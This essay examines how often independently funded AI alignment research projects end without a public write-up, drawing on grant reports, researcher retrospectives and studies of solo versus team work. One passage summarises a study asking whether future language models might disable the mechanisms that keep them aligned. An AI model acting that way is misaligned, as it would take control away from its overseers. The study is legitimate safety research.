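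The same person had the impression that grantees, including those whose projects had failed, tended to work too much compared with people in similarly paid or demanding jobs. Fund managers have an interest in thinking well of the people they chose, but they talk to more of these grantees than anyone else. If the impression is accurate, a missing write-up seldom means that someone took the money and did nothing.

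Parikh said he had become less enthusiastic about speculative advocacy projects, partly because progress reports showed that they rarely worked out, although the fund had funded few of them. The fund should have been able to assess independent alignment research in the same way, since it had many more reports on that work.

One participant wrote that they had looked into EA Funds in 2022 and found hundreds of grants but no published assessments of how any had gone. Someone then pointed them to Sempere's review. They were glad to learn of it, but thought that a review of about two dozen grants from a single fund did not change the overall picture.

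Cost partly explains the lack of assessments. Participants suggested spending 2% of a fund's money on evaluation, or between 2% and 8%. The LTFF's average grant is about $42,000, and 2% of that is about $840. That might pay for a search and a conversation with the grantee, but not for an expert to work through a year of technical research. A cheaper proposal was to send each grantee an automated form showing what they had promised, ask how it had gone, and have a person audit a random selection of the answers. The participant who had complained about the lack of assessments doubted that incentives would ever be good enough to make self-assessments trustworthy, and preferred outside evaluators even if they only checked whether a project had happened.

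That minimal check would be enough to count the projects that end with nothing public. It would give little information about quality, but it would separate grantees who left no record from those whose work is hard to find.

### Outcomes in the 2023–24 payout report

Zhang and colleagues' report on the eleven months to March 2024 has 129 public entries. Seven are highlighted grants, each described in several paragraphs. The other 122 each have a name, an amount, a date and a short description of the purpose, but no results.

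Three of the seven highlighted entries have a paragraph headed "Outcomes", and the one on Logan Smith describes results without that heading. These four make up 3% of the 129 entries. The other 97% contain almost no information about how many of that year's solo projects worked.

All four describe successful work. The smallest, a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer for computing time, may be the most informative. Clymer wanted to know whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also do so on hard ones. In general they did not, even when they apparently had the information to answer correctly. He and his coauthors published the paper and a benchmark, a set of tests other researchers can use. The finding was discouraging, but the project left a clear record that others could build on for very little money.

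The LTFF can fairly be criticized for having no regular practice of updating its old grant lists with outcomes. It isn't to blame for every missing outcome, though, because some of the grants in the list dated from April 2024 and had barely begun. An outsider could try to fill in the outcomes, since 98 of the short entries name a person or organization, and dozens of them are for individuals doing technical research.

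That outsider could not trace 38 of the 142 grants, or 27%. The 129 public entries include 25 anonymous grants, worth about $790,000, and another 13 grants, worth about $530,000, are unreported. If someone traced all 104 named grants and found that 26 had fallen short, the true share for the whole list could still be anywhere from 18% to 45%, depending on the other 38. That range is as wide as the one in Sempere's table.

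Hidden grants can be large. The largest entry in the list of short descriptions is $275,000 for an anonymous recipient to build a platform for interpretability research on language models. The grant's purpose is public, but no one outside the fund can easily tell whether the platform exists.

Zhang had become slightly more skeptical of anonymous grants over the year. He thought the option had originally been for people who had sensitive personal reasons or whose findings might be dangerous to share. Some grantees, he believed, now chose it because having a public funder could be annoying. He could understand this in individual cases but thought the practice made it harder for everyone to know what was going on. At least one other manager disagreed.

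The previous report had a larger gap of the same kind. Bergal and colleagues wrote that 52 grantees had asked for no public report between January 2022 and April 2023. But that report also contains an example of a funder following up on a decision. Zhang had recommended $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, and published his notes from March 2022 with an addendum from June 2023. He wrote in the addendum that the team was doing about as well as he had hoped or somewhat better, but that he had grown more confused about the grant's value, partly because money had since become scarcer. A few paragraphs like these on a random selection of solo alignment grants, covering what the funder expected, what happened and how the funder's view changed, would be more useful than a long list of purposes.

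### Renewals and the funding threshold

When outcomes aren't published, a second grant is often the best public sign that a funder was satisfied with the first. The LTFF granted $220,000 to Alex Turner, whom it had supported since 2019, for a year of alignment research. In an explanation included by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka wrote that he had never been very excited about the directions Turner chose, but thought the work was of high quality and had produced more insight than he expected. He considered the grants to Turner probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

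Other renewals depended less on the manager's own opinion of the work. The fund also gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, after an earlier grant of similar size. Habryka had engaged relatively little with her main research, which is highly technical, and had not found anyone who could explain it to him clearly. He relied on positive references and on her contributions to other discussions. Both researchers got more money, but the two decisions are not equally strong evidence about their research.

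A researcher's failure to get a renewal is even harder to interpret. The Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictionalized applications near its threshold, some narrowly accepted and others narrowly rejected. One was for $60,000 to continue six months of independent research on detecting deception in language models. The applicant had published at major machine learning venues and expanded a volunteering program from 20 people to more than 150. The fund's managers altered the details to protect the real applicants, but they evidently considered someone with a solid record borderline.

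An earlier list of the most promising applications the Long-Term Future Fund had recently turned down included one for about $25,000 to continue research on a language model that plays chess. The applicant wanted to make the model less aggressive, build a simpler one for comparison and write an article about AI safety. The fund had thought the work nearly good enough to pay for, but if the applicant stopped after the rejection, an outsider would find a half-finished project and might assume that the idea had failed or the researcher had lost interest.

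The LTFF also raised its threshold at the end of 2022, when money for this kind of work became scarcer. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. In the summer of 2023, the fund also put the weakest 40% or so of the grants that met the new standard on hold until it could raise more money. According to Zhang and colleagues, the threshold peaked around September 2023 and later fell to roughly its level at the start of that year. The fund then became stricter about interpretability projects because other funders had grown more interested in them.

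A researcher whose stipend ran out in September 2023 could therefore have been doing better work than one who got a renewal in early 2022. Treating the end of funding as a sign of failure partly measures how much money the fund had. So does counting renewals as successes, because a well-funded LTFF would have renewed more people whatever they had produced.

### Evaluations by other organizations

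Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* reports that the charity evaluator examined the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it. It was evaluating the fund as a place to donate, and it explains that such evaluations assess whether a grantmaker is among the most cost-effective options in its area. A fund could pass even if most of its grants failed, as long as the successes were large enough, so a favorable verdict is very weak evidence of how often solo projects finish.

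Giving What We Can also decided it could not use its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF to judge the new Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team and scope. Parikh thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of the particular people who ran it. Giving What We Can had hoped to complete several evaluations of grantmakers working on catastrophic risks in 2026, but only one of the eight it approached, a nuclear weapons fund, was ready. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the AI fund in early 2027.

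EA Funds promised the new fund's first quarterly report before the end of 2026, and it does not seem to have come out by early December. The fund plans to include private grants in its aggregate figures even when it leaves them out of the public database. If those figures cover outcomes as well as amounts, readers will know for the first time how the unlisted grants compare with the rest.

The first report is unlikely to settle much about research, though. A six-month project that began in September 2026 will not finish until about March 2027, and any paper may take longer. The LTFF's old progress reports could provide an answer sooner. An evaluator could estimate the share of solo alignment grants that fell short to within about ten percentage points by drawing 75 to 100 of them at random and finding out what happened to every one.

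## How a project stops without a write-up

Funders' private reports might show how often projects end without a public record. Accounts by researchers who stopped, stalled or changed direction make it easier to learn how this happens. Few are as detailed as Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), which he posted on LessWrong after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. He added dated notes until May 2021, so readers can distinguish his explanation when he left from his later ones.

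### Richard Möhn's four years

Möhn finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. From April 2016 he spent a year as a research student at the university there, experimenting with what happens when people interrupt a program that learns by trial and error. He wrote a post about the questions this raised and spent a lot of time trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organization.

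In 2017 he took part-time work to support himself and began programming a method for planning under uncertainty, hoping it would persuade BERI to hire him. He then spent several months helping other people earn money for effective altruist causes. In 2018 he applied to Ought, which had a program based on Paul Christiano's idea that a person could answer a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who could do the same. Ought did not hire him, but he wrote improvements to its program anyway.

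Christiano paid for nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn left his job and wrote a more elaborate program of the same kind. In June he more or less started over. He read about alignment, listed 23 possible projects, and chose one on what happens to one of Christiano's training methods when the person supervising it makes mistakes. He studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, adapted some existing code and ran experiments. He also kept a calendar of alignment events and organized an online writing group.

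When the money ended, he applied to the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams spend a few months on a research project, had accepted him for its Toronto round and chosen his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't find the money to live on from March through May, when the camp ran. He announced his departure on 12 March 2020 and later found a software engineering job.

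Möhn left the field, but his timeline lists five code repositories, the post on his early experiments and the 23 project ideas, for which a master's student later thanked him. He also coordinated applications for another AI Safety Camp the following winter. For his last project, the timeline mentions analyses and code but no post on what the experiments found. Counting public outputs or departures from the field would not reveal this missing summary.

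### What he blamed at the time and what he added

In the original post, Möhn called funding the main requirement because it gave him time for everything else. He thought his results had not been good enough for Christiano to keep paying him, and that he did not know the right people to convince the fund managers of his potential. His diagram of the requirements had loops because he needed results and relationships to get money, and needed money to have time to work on them.

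Living in Kagoshima made this harder. He did not run into alignment researchers in daily life, he had missed the best opportunities to travel to them, and for family reasons he did not want to move. He also blamed himself for knowing too little mathematics and machine learning, and for a habit of dawdling that he had got under control only in early 2020. He did not think anyone else should have acted differently.

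Two weeks later he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get hired from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. That spring he told a reader he would have liked a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call, who would have noticed the gap in his knowledge and told him to study. In December he partly changed his mind. He wrote that starting with projects had perhaps been fine, but they should all have been in one area, so that each built on the last. That area might have been programming language theory, which already interested him. In May 2021 he added that he would also have kept up relationships with researchers in that area.

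The later notes are more about strategy and less about money. Möhn may have understood his situation better with distance, but the notes don't fully agree. In one he recommends studying first, and in another he accepts starting with projects. His timeline records his changes of subject and his motive for the 2017 project, which was to impress one particular employer. He is guessing that staying in one area would have saved his career. He is also guessing why the two funds rejected him, since he did not report any reasons from them.

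Applying for jobs also took time away from research. Möhn told another reader that a single application used to take him up to a week.

### A team project that ran too long

For a software developer who moved into AI safety in 2022, stopping a project was a bigger problem than money. In 2023 the developer joined a project at AI Safety Camp and worked on it for 453 hours over 10 to 12 months, roughly ten hours a week. The developer later thought the team should have stopped after its presentation at the end of the camp and published what it had, because the extra months did not improve the results. The team eventually got a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, but the developer still thought carrying on had been a mistake and now recommends projects of one or two months that senior researchers have approved.

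This was a team, so having colleagues evidently does not guarantee that somebody will stop the project. The case can't show whether a person working alone would have stopped sooner. Teammates may notice that the results aren't improving, but they may also keep going because nobody wants to let the others down.

The project ended with a paper, so it is more useful as an example of a risk the team took than as an example of failure. The team had something it could have published when the camp ended. If its members had lost interest in the months that followed, the presentation might have been the only trace of their work.

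### Two failed projects with public notes

A researcher who writes as BorisTheBrave spent the first half of 2025 on sabbatical, learning about AI safety partly through independent projects. In June he published *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, which describes three that did not work out. Each description is a few paragraphs long and links to a brief write-up and code.

One project was about how language models multiply. Earlier research by Subhash Kantamneni had found that models add whole numbers using a helix-like representation, in which one direction in the model's internal activity rises steadily with the number while other parts go around in circles, like the hands of a clock. BorisTheBrave wondered whether models multiply the same way after converting numbers to logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

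He adapted the original code and found a direction that tracked the logarithm of the number, but changing it had no significant effect, and he found no equivalent of the circles. He suggested several reasons why the analogy might fail, including that networks of this type have trouble computing logarithms and that the circles reflect patterns, such as a number's last digit, that have no counterpart in logarithms. Someone who has the same idea can start from his code and will know that finding the logarithm direction isn't enough.

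In another project he trained small networks to memorize randomly chosen true-or-false facts. He hoped to learn why it is so hard to see how language models store factual knowledge, a problem that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had told him was "cursed". The networks typically memorized about two bits per parameter, so a network with 10,000 adjustable numbers could store about 20,000 such facts. He later found out that this was already a standard result. He also concluded that what the networks learned depended on coincidences among the random facts, which left little to interpret. Readers can check their own experiments against the two-bit figure, and they have a reason to try a different approach to the problem.

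One commenter thought the title was misleading, because a project with a write-up and code had got "further than most failed projects get". This was an impression, not based on a count. BorisTheBrave had included only projects he thought still had something worth reporting, and the commenter was more curious about those that had stopped earlier. The commenter also found that the code for the third project, on a simplified kind of sparse autoencoder, was in a private repository.

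### Stopping dates and failure criteria

The camp team apparently hadn't agreed when to stop, but setting a stopping point does not always help. The former contractor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wrote *Retrospective 12 [sic] Months Since MIRI* set a date to stop and reevaluate, let it pass, grew embarrassed about the lack of progress and never published a summary of that period.

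Lawrence Chan posted a proposal titled *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment* on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding from donors. He asked for about $30,000 to cover three months of full-time work, much of it on adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. He wrote that he would consider the effort a failure if it didn't produce at least two literature reviews, a blog post, and a toy problem with preliminary results.

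Other groups then took up much of what Chan had planned to explore. He switched to the theory of interpretability and completed two papers with collaborators. His final report does not mention a second literature review, so he may have failed his own criterion as written, though two papers are plainly a better outcome than what he had promised. Outsiders can compare results with a criterion written in advance, but somebody has to revise it when the subject changes.

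Chan had already published independent research and had planned from the start to find collaborators, so he would probably have written something up even without a stopping criterion. The accounts document projects that ran past sensible stopping points, but the claim that better stopping rules would have produced more write-ups is only an inference.

### Money that ends before the writing

Alexander Bistagne's updates on Manifund cover a much smaller grant from beginning to end. He wanted to prove that no general procedure can verify a certain kind of alignment in a broad class of programs. He promised to submit an edited draft to the AI Alignment Forum on August 23 if he received at least $6,000, and donors gave $6,070. Around the beginning of September, he needed to take other work to pay his bills, which delayed the project.

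Bistagne later posted a draft on LessWrong and submitted it to the Forum, which rejected it. When he reread it with a friend, he noticed unnecessary definitions and serious problems with the order of the argument, and decided that he needed a break. When he returned, he planned to write a shorter draft with more examples, get at least three rounds of comments, give a talk, and submit again. He was also looking for a coauthor or mentor. Without more funding, he could reliably commit only ten hours a week. He said he would consider the project finished after "peer-review or thorough refutation", both of which depended on other people reading it.

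He eventually closed the project himself, writing that his results were not especially clear and that he could not in good faith ask for more money without "an environment conducive to AI safety research". His first draft is still public, but a version he thought other people could follow never appeared.

Bistagne's updates document that paid work caused the delay and that time for a redraft was short. Other projects may stop for similar reasons, though this is an inference. Writing usually comes near the end of a project, when a researcher without a salary also has to look for the next grant or job, and that search will often take priority. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects go without a write-up for this reason.

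Larger sums can run out too. A founder who spent about 18 months, often alone, working on software to automate safety research came to think that grants too small for the work might do more harm than good, because his had kept him trying without giving him enough money to finish. Chan instead paid his own way at first and hoped that donors would reimburse him if the work went well. That gives a researcher a strong reason to write something up, but only people with savings can afford it.

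### Changes of subject

Lucy Farnik, another researcher with a Manifund grant, set out to interpret "goals" inside language models. This turned out to be too difficult, so she moved to easier problems, as her proposal had said she would. She spent some time studying how models represent grammar, then switched to how they pass intermediate results from one layer to the next. Her update describes the new direction in some detail but gives no findings about grammar.

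Farnik may have published her earlier results elsewhere, or there may have been nothing worth reporting. But results can easily get lost when a researcher changes projects, because the next report to a funder will focus on the current project, and a few weeks on an earlier one may get half a sentence. Farnik and Möhn both document their changes of subject, but it is an inference in her case, and a reasonable suspicion in his, that they left results unreported.

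About six months later, Farnik explained that she had meant that update to be her last and had forgotten to close the project. Until then, the grant looked unfinished on its page, though only some paperwork was missing.

A funder's follow-up shows that silence often has an innocent explanation. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* gives the results of grants from the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of which had nothing to do with alignment. One brain researcher found the work harder than expected, moved to something else and returned the money. Of the 40 entries for the first round, 13 record no new update from the grantee, but 12 of those 13 include some other information. One silent grantee had apparently started a PhD, another ran a university AI safety group, and a third had made proposals that influenced Congress. Some grantees said the request for an update had gone to their spam folders. Sempere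 had the same experience with a few silent LTFF grantees.

### Embarrassment and the reward for negative results

Embarrassment is hard to study because people who feel it have a reason not to say so. The former contractor admitted to it directly. The founder of the automation company kept his work to himself because his standards were so high that he rarely thought any of it was ready to show.

Even established researchers put off the parts of a project they dislike. Abram Demski recorded most of the meetings for a 2025 project so that he could publish them as videos, but he hated listening to himself talk and found it hard to review the edits. He had published papers in the meantime, so the videos were delayed, but the project was not abandoned. He wrote his *Understanding Trust Project Update* mainly because Manifund had nudged him for one. A reminder was enough in his case, and reminders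 are among the cheapest things a funder could try.

Researchers in other fields seem to worry more about whether publishing is worthwhile than about embarrassment. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports a survey by the publisher Springer Nature in which 1,489 respondents had null results that they had never tried to share, although they thought sharing such results was important. A null result is one in which the expected effect does not appear. Asked about their concerns, 69% said that journals were unlikely to accept such papers, 32% saw no incentive to share them, and 16% worried about feeling embarrassed or like a failure. Embarrassment probably doesn't outweigh the other concerns, even if respondents understated it.

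The fear of rejection may also be exaggerated. Among 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58% said the journal had accepted their most recent one, though they may have submitted only their best. This fear should matter less in alignment, where anyone can post on LessWrong without going through a journal. If researchers still don't write up negative results, it is more likely because doing so takes time and brings little reward.

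Researchers often abandon null results before submitting them to a journal. The political scientist Neil Malhotra and his colleagues followed up a set of social science studies and found that researchers had never written up 65% of those with null results. Many of the researchers said they expected journals to reject the papers or did not find the results interesting enough.

Aaron Scher considered a remedy in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans in advance, and a journal would guarantee to publish the results whatever they were. He concluded that this probably wasn't a good idea, because it needed a lot of cooperation and the write-ups might take more effort than they were worth. He preferred less demanding measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

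Scher also objected that readers learn almost nothing from a report that a technique failed unless they believe the person applied it competently. This objection applies especially to unknown researchers working alone. Readers may trust a well-known laboratory because of its earlier work, but a newcomer has to show enough of the method for others to check. BorisTheBrave's account of the multiplication project does this fairly well, because it includes the code, what he tried and why he thinks it failed.

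Some people reduce the effort of writing up by publishing rougher work. In *Research Notes Oct 2024*, Nicky Case (2024) shared notes on independent alignment projects that were still at the prototype stage and invited readers to build on them. Case apologized that the notes were sloppier and more technical than usual. They may be harder to read, but readers will have them even if Case never finishes the projects.

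### Who writes retrospectives

People who publish accounts of their failures are not typical of people who fail. Möhn had organized a writing group, and BorisTheBrave had already published several projects that went well. Someone who finds writing painful, feels ashamed of the outcome or has stopped reading LessWrong is less likely to publish such an account, and may be more likely to abandon a project without a write-up.

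When projects stop without a write-up, readers can misjudge why projects stop as well as how much work was done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 projects stop, 100 because the money ran out and 100 because the researcher got stuck and felt ashamed. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second publish retrospectives, readers will see 20 stories about money and five about shame. They might reasonably conclude that money ended 80% of the projects, when it ended half. Reading more retrospectives would not correct the mistake, because researchers who ran out of money would still be more likely to write them.

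Some authors warn readers not to treat their experience as typical. *My first year in AI alignment*, by someone who became an independent researcher in 2022, suggests treating the story as evidence of how much experiences vary, not of what is average. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, by a former developer who failed to find a job in AI policy, tells readers who want career advice to look for a good survey with a meaningful sample.

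Updates that a funder requests should be somewhat less biased than essays people volunteer. Bistagne and Farnik both answered standard questions about their results and spending to close their grants, and neither seems to have set out to write a lesson for others. Their updates are short and sometimes incomplete, but they include ordinary details that a polished retrospective might leave out, such as paid work that delayed a draft or a form someone forgot to submit.

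## Whether working alone is the cause

The former contractor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who let his own stopping date pass eventually got unstuck, and he thought other people helped a lot. His retrospective is the best first-hand evidence that isolation makes research go badly, because it describes the same person working alone and then around others within a few months. But so much else changed in those months that it is hard to tell what got him unstuck.

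### A stalled autumn and a month in London

His project at MIRI ended in September 2023. MIRI had traditionally said that its own research was hard and terrible, but that nobody else's had a chance of making AI safe. After a year there, he agreed with the first claim but was unsure of the second. He planned to find out by reading, thinking, writing and talking to lots of people, then to stop and reevaluate at the end of the month.

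When the date came, he still didn't know what to do next. He felt he needed only a little more thinking, so he didn't set another date and went on for two more months. He mapped out the disagreements, tried different ways of making them precise and wrote dialogues with himself, while getting less and less done. He began to dread sitting down at his desk. Each time he resolved to give up and just make a decision, he found he didn't know what to decide. By then he was avoiding people because he was upset and embarrassed about his lack of progress.

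He got out of this by lowering his ambitions. He couldn't work out which research mattered most, so he settled for learning whatever skills other people were offering to teach, and most of the mentoring was in experimental work. On 6 January he flew to London for ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering, where he also got to know people in LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers. He easily worked ten-hour days and enjoyed them. When he explained his half-formed ideas to people there, he sometimes found a better way to put them. By mid-January he had the beginnings of a research project. A researcher from Apollo, a group that evaluates AI models, then spent a weekend helping him build a rough version of the experiment, which worked well enough to show them what to try next.

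The project ended in a paper, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, in which Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked whether future language models might come to disable the mechanisms that keep them aligned. In the models they tested, two risk factors increased with scale and capability: the tendency to step back from a task and reconsider priorities, and the instability of preferences. The question came directly out of the autumn when work had stalled. The contractor had wanted to know whether MIRI's style of research was necessary, and he now had an experiment that bore on the answer.

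The timing suggests that company helped but doesn't prove it, because his work changed too. In the autumn he was trying to settle a dispute about the whole field, while in January he was learning to write better code on a course with a timetable, which his private investigation had lacked. He gave some of the credit to the people around him and some to no longer feeling that he had to work everything out as soon as possible. He also went to London after a very bad few months, and people at a low point often improve somewhat whatever they do next. He arrived with what he called a "huge pile of disorganized insights", so the lonely months may have supplied the material that he put in order in London.

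His isolation was also partly a result of the trouble. He had intended to talk to lots of people, but he withdrew after the work stalled. Anyone who visited him in November would have found an isolated researcher getting nothing done, and might easily have assumed the isolation came first. More likely each made the other worse, since being stuck made him avoid the people who could have helped him.

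The details he gave are better evidence than the timing. He could name conversations in which an idea became clearer, and a weekend when another researcher helped him turn an idea into a working experiment. He would probably have missed both if he had taken the same course alone at home.

He next worked with two teams in turn, and the second round went better than the first, which is evidence that experience matters as well as company. For the first round, he recruited four people to continue the project through SPAR, a program that matches mentors with part-time researchers. He still put off questions that might have forced him to abandon a large piece of work, and the team spent far too long building on wrong assumptions. They spent weeks adjusting the same code. He also felt some pressure to include everyone's work in the final write-up, which made it harder to change direction. He thought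 the second round, with new people, went better because he had become better at managing a project.

### Company, criticism and feedback from the problem

Someone who works alone may lack several things that a lab would provide, and these help in different ways. *My first year in AI alignment* gives a clear example. Its author has a lifelong attention problem, and by mid-2022 had found that the best remedy so far was to pay someone to sit nearby. These companions didn't need to know anything about alignment. Most were graduate students who had their own computer work to do and accepted the minimum wage. The author spent about 20% of the time talking through problems with them, and estimated that every extra hour of company led to an extra hour of research.

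The author had no research partners, mentors or mentees, and considered this a failure. Regular colleagues would have quickly checked whether ideas made sense, suggested their own, and passed on news of opportunities. But the author listed the lack of feedback from reality as a separate problem. In an experiment, a bad idea often produces a bad result. The author was trying to define what optimization is, which is a theoretical question with no such test, and could not tell how to divide the time between learning mathematics, reading other people's work and writing. Friends who heard the details mostly reacted with something like "huh, neat", without objecting to them or saying they could use them.

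The author was talking to people, at least sometimes, and still couldn't tell whether a year's work was any good. One would expect this if hard problems, rather than solitude, explain much of the slow progress.

The replies to the post suggest, though, that working alone contributes to duplicated projects and missed readers. One reader loved the author's posts on optimization and thought the promised result would be hugely valuable. Another, dissatisfied with what was already on LessWrong, had started a separate project on the same subject and expected to suspend or abandon it within a couple of weeks. This reader offered to show the author their progress and suggested that the author could save other researchers time by sharing unfinished work too. Even when nobody can yet say whether a theory is right, colleagues can tell a researcher whether anyone wants it and who else is working on it.

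In London, the former MIRI contractor got company, criticism and a quick experimental test in the same month, so his case can't show which mattered most. They also differ a lot in cost. A desk in a shared office costs much less than an hour a week with an experienced researcher, and switching to a topic that an experiment can test may cost nothing.

### Who ends up working alone

Funders have long assumed that working alone is hard on people. Zhang and colleagues reported that when LTFF managers considered Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree, they thought it carried lower risks and personal costs than independent research, because academia tends to provide more social support and mental health safeguards. They thought this was especially true of master's degrees, as opposed to PhDs, and that Mukobi's familiarity with Stanford would help. But they expected him to get less mentoring on alignment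 than someone extending a stay at MATS, a research training program, so he might also get less of the criticism he needed.

The managers had dealt with many grantees, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they gave no figures, and they were comparing effects on people's welfare more than on their research. Not everyone at the fund saw universities as safer, either. One manager, in an exchange with a critic who had brought up PhD students' mental health, was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, while accepting that independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people.

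Mukobi's grant also illustrates a problem with comparing the two groups. The managers believed he was better than the median MATS graduate at motivating himself and finding his own research directions, which are the skills a person needs to work alone. The grant sent him to a university, and this kind of selection makes independent researchers look worse as a group.

The strategy of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) made this kind of sorting likely. When readers asked about its support for independent researchers, Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, said he was happy to provide "bridge" funding for people who didn't quite meet employers' hiring bar but probably would in a few years. Employers avoid risky candidates because firing people damages morale and probation takes up supervisors' time. A grant let such a candidate build a portfolio first. For longer solo projects, Gleave wanted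 a convincing case that no organization would be a good home for the applicant. Other managers worried more about bad incentives in established organizations, especially in academia, and were more willing to fund solo work.

But failing to get a job was weak evidence about ability. One participant argued that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that many people who missed out could have done them well. Gleave largely agreed, and said he often saw PhD programs in AI reject extremely talented people who would have got in a few years earlier. One manager estimated around that time that most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still mentoring people properly. At that rate, an organization with 20 staff can add two to six people a year, however good the applicants are.

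Sorting alone could produce a large gap in completion rates. In a made-up group of 100 people who want to do alignment research, suppose that wherever they work, 40 finish 70% of their projects and the other 60 finish 30%. Employers hire 30 people, all from the stronger group, and those 30 finish 70% of their projects. The 70 who remain independent, 10 stronger and 60 weaker, finish about 36%. Working alone would appear to cut the completion rate in half, although it has no effect on anyone in the example. If employers chose less accurately, as the participant's argument implies, the gap would be smaller.

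The cause is just as hard to identify in individual cases. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Richard Möhn blamed both his distance from research centers and his weak grasp of machine learning. Isolation may have prolonged his inexperience, or he might have struggled for several years even if he had lived near other researchers in London.

The participant who defended solo work against Gleave also argued that the founders of the existing AI safety organizations had no mentors in the subject, and that those organizations were in a sense collaborations among formerly independent researchers that had become permanent. This shows that some people can succeed without supervision, but not how many tried, and many of the founders evidently had each other to work with. Gleave said he would become more enthusiastic about long-term solo work if communities of independent researchers began to flourish.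 He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but that in 2020 working independently was still much worse than having an organization.

### Groups that failed

Working with others creates problems of its own. The founder who tried to automate safety research, and raised $125,000 from investors after failing to win grants, went through two cofounders in about a year. He parted from one in October 2025 and the other in late January 2026, both times on good terms. Both splits took up his time and brought legal and administrative work. He blamed himself for ignoring his doubts about the partnerships, and thought he should have either ended them sooner or worked alone from the start.

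His company had other problems that cofounders could not easily have solved. AI companies kept releasing their own versions of tools he had built. He was doing the work of an organizer, a research engineer and a cloud engineer, and raising money took up much of the rest of his time. But he also admitted that he had built the product for himself and hardly shown it to anyone. When a friend tried it in February 2026, more than a year after he began, the friend couldn't figure out the interface. Having a cofounder had not exposed the product to outside criticism, because a cofounder already knows how the interface works.

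Some of his clearest progress came after the second split. He raised his system's average score on a public benchmark of AI research tasks from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, spending about $30,000 on computing. He could see from the score whether each change had helped. This suggests that fast, clear feedback can make up for a lack of colleagues, at least for a while. He was burned out soon afterward and had little interest in continuing alone.

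Another organizer set up a program of up to five weeks for people to try to solve the hard part of alignment. It attracted 298 sign-ups, but only about 15 people (5%) took part. It started two weeks late and was somewhat disorganized. The organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, expecting to share the work with more technical teammates, but found that nobody else had the necessary mix of knowledge, communication skills and free time. A teammate wrote software to rank the applicants. The organizer suspected it was too complicated but didn't want to discourage a volunteer, and spent several days fixing it. Reading the applications by hand turned out to be faster. Guides to the research topics also took much longer than planned, because the team first had to learn a lot of mathematics.

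Someone working alone would not have had to be polite about the software. The other mistakes came mostly from inexperience and too short a schedule. Next time, the organizer planned to allow at least three months and promise feedback to only 50 people. The program is also an example of failed teaching more than failed research, since the account includes little about what the 15 participants produced. Afterward the organizer moved into shared housing with other alignment researchers, and reported much less stress and a colleague who quickly pointed out flaws in ideas. So even after a group project went wrong, the organizer wanted more contact with researchers, though less formal contact.

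Both cases show that having colleagues is not enough to make a project succeed. They don't show whether solo projects fail more often, because nobody has counted how many such groups formed and how they turned out.

### Studies of lone inventors and solo authors

Researchers who study innovation have much larger samples. In *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021) noted that earlier work had consistently found lone inventors less likely than teams to produce breakthroughs. They used patents from 1985 to 2009 to check whether this depends on the kind of work. Working alone lowered the chance of a breakthrough for utility patents, which cover how an invention functions, but they found no such disadvantage for design patents, which cover how a product looks.

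They thought this was because design is hard to divide up. One engineer can work on a car's brakes while another works on the engine, but two designers can't easily split the shape of a chair between them. They tested this within the utility patents and found that lone inventors did relatively better when an invention was hard to break into parts, because teams then had to spend more effort on coordination. This resembles Nate Soares's observation that the best alignment researchers do not speed each other up. If he was right, conceptual alignment research may be more like designing a chair than building a car, and adding people to a project may help less than in engineering.

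Lone inventors also gained more than teams did from past collaboration. With that experience, they could even outperform teams on inventions that were hard to divide into parts. Someone who leaves a laboratory after several joint projects may therefore do very well alone. This matters for grants to beginners, because a newcomer who has never had a research colleague lacks the experience that seems to make working alone productive.

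Studies of scientific papers have produced a livelier argument. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a measure called the disruption index, which depends on what later authors cite:

Disruption = (works citing only the paper − works citing both the paper and its references) ÷ (all works citing the paper, its references or both)

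If 60 later works cite the paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A high score means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, and a negative score means they mostly treated it as a development of earlier work.

About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Solo authors were also as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations. The pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computer science, which makes it harder to apply to AI. Researchers in those fields usually publish in conference proceedings, and the database covered only journals.

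Selection was a concern here too, since people who write alone may differ from people who join large teams. In the preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists as they moved between teams of different sizes, and also accounted for subject matter. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained. Nobody has made a comparison like this for alignment researchers, and it would be more useful than further retrospectives.

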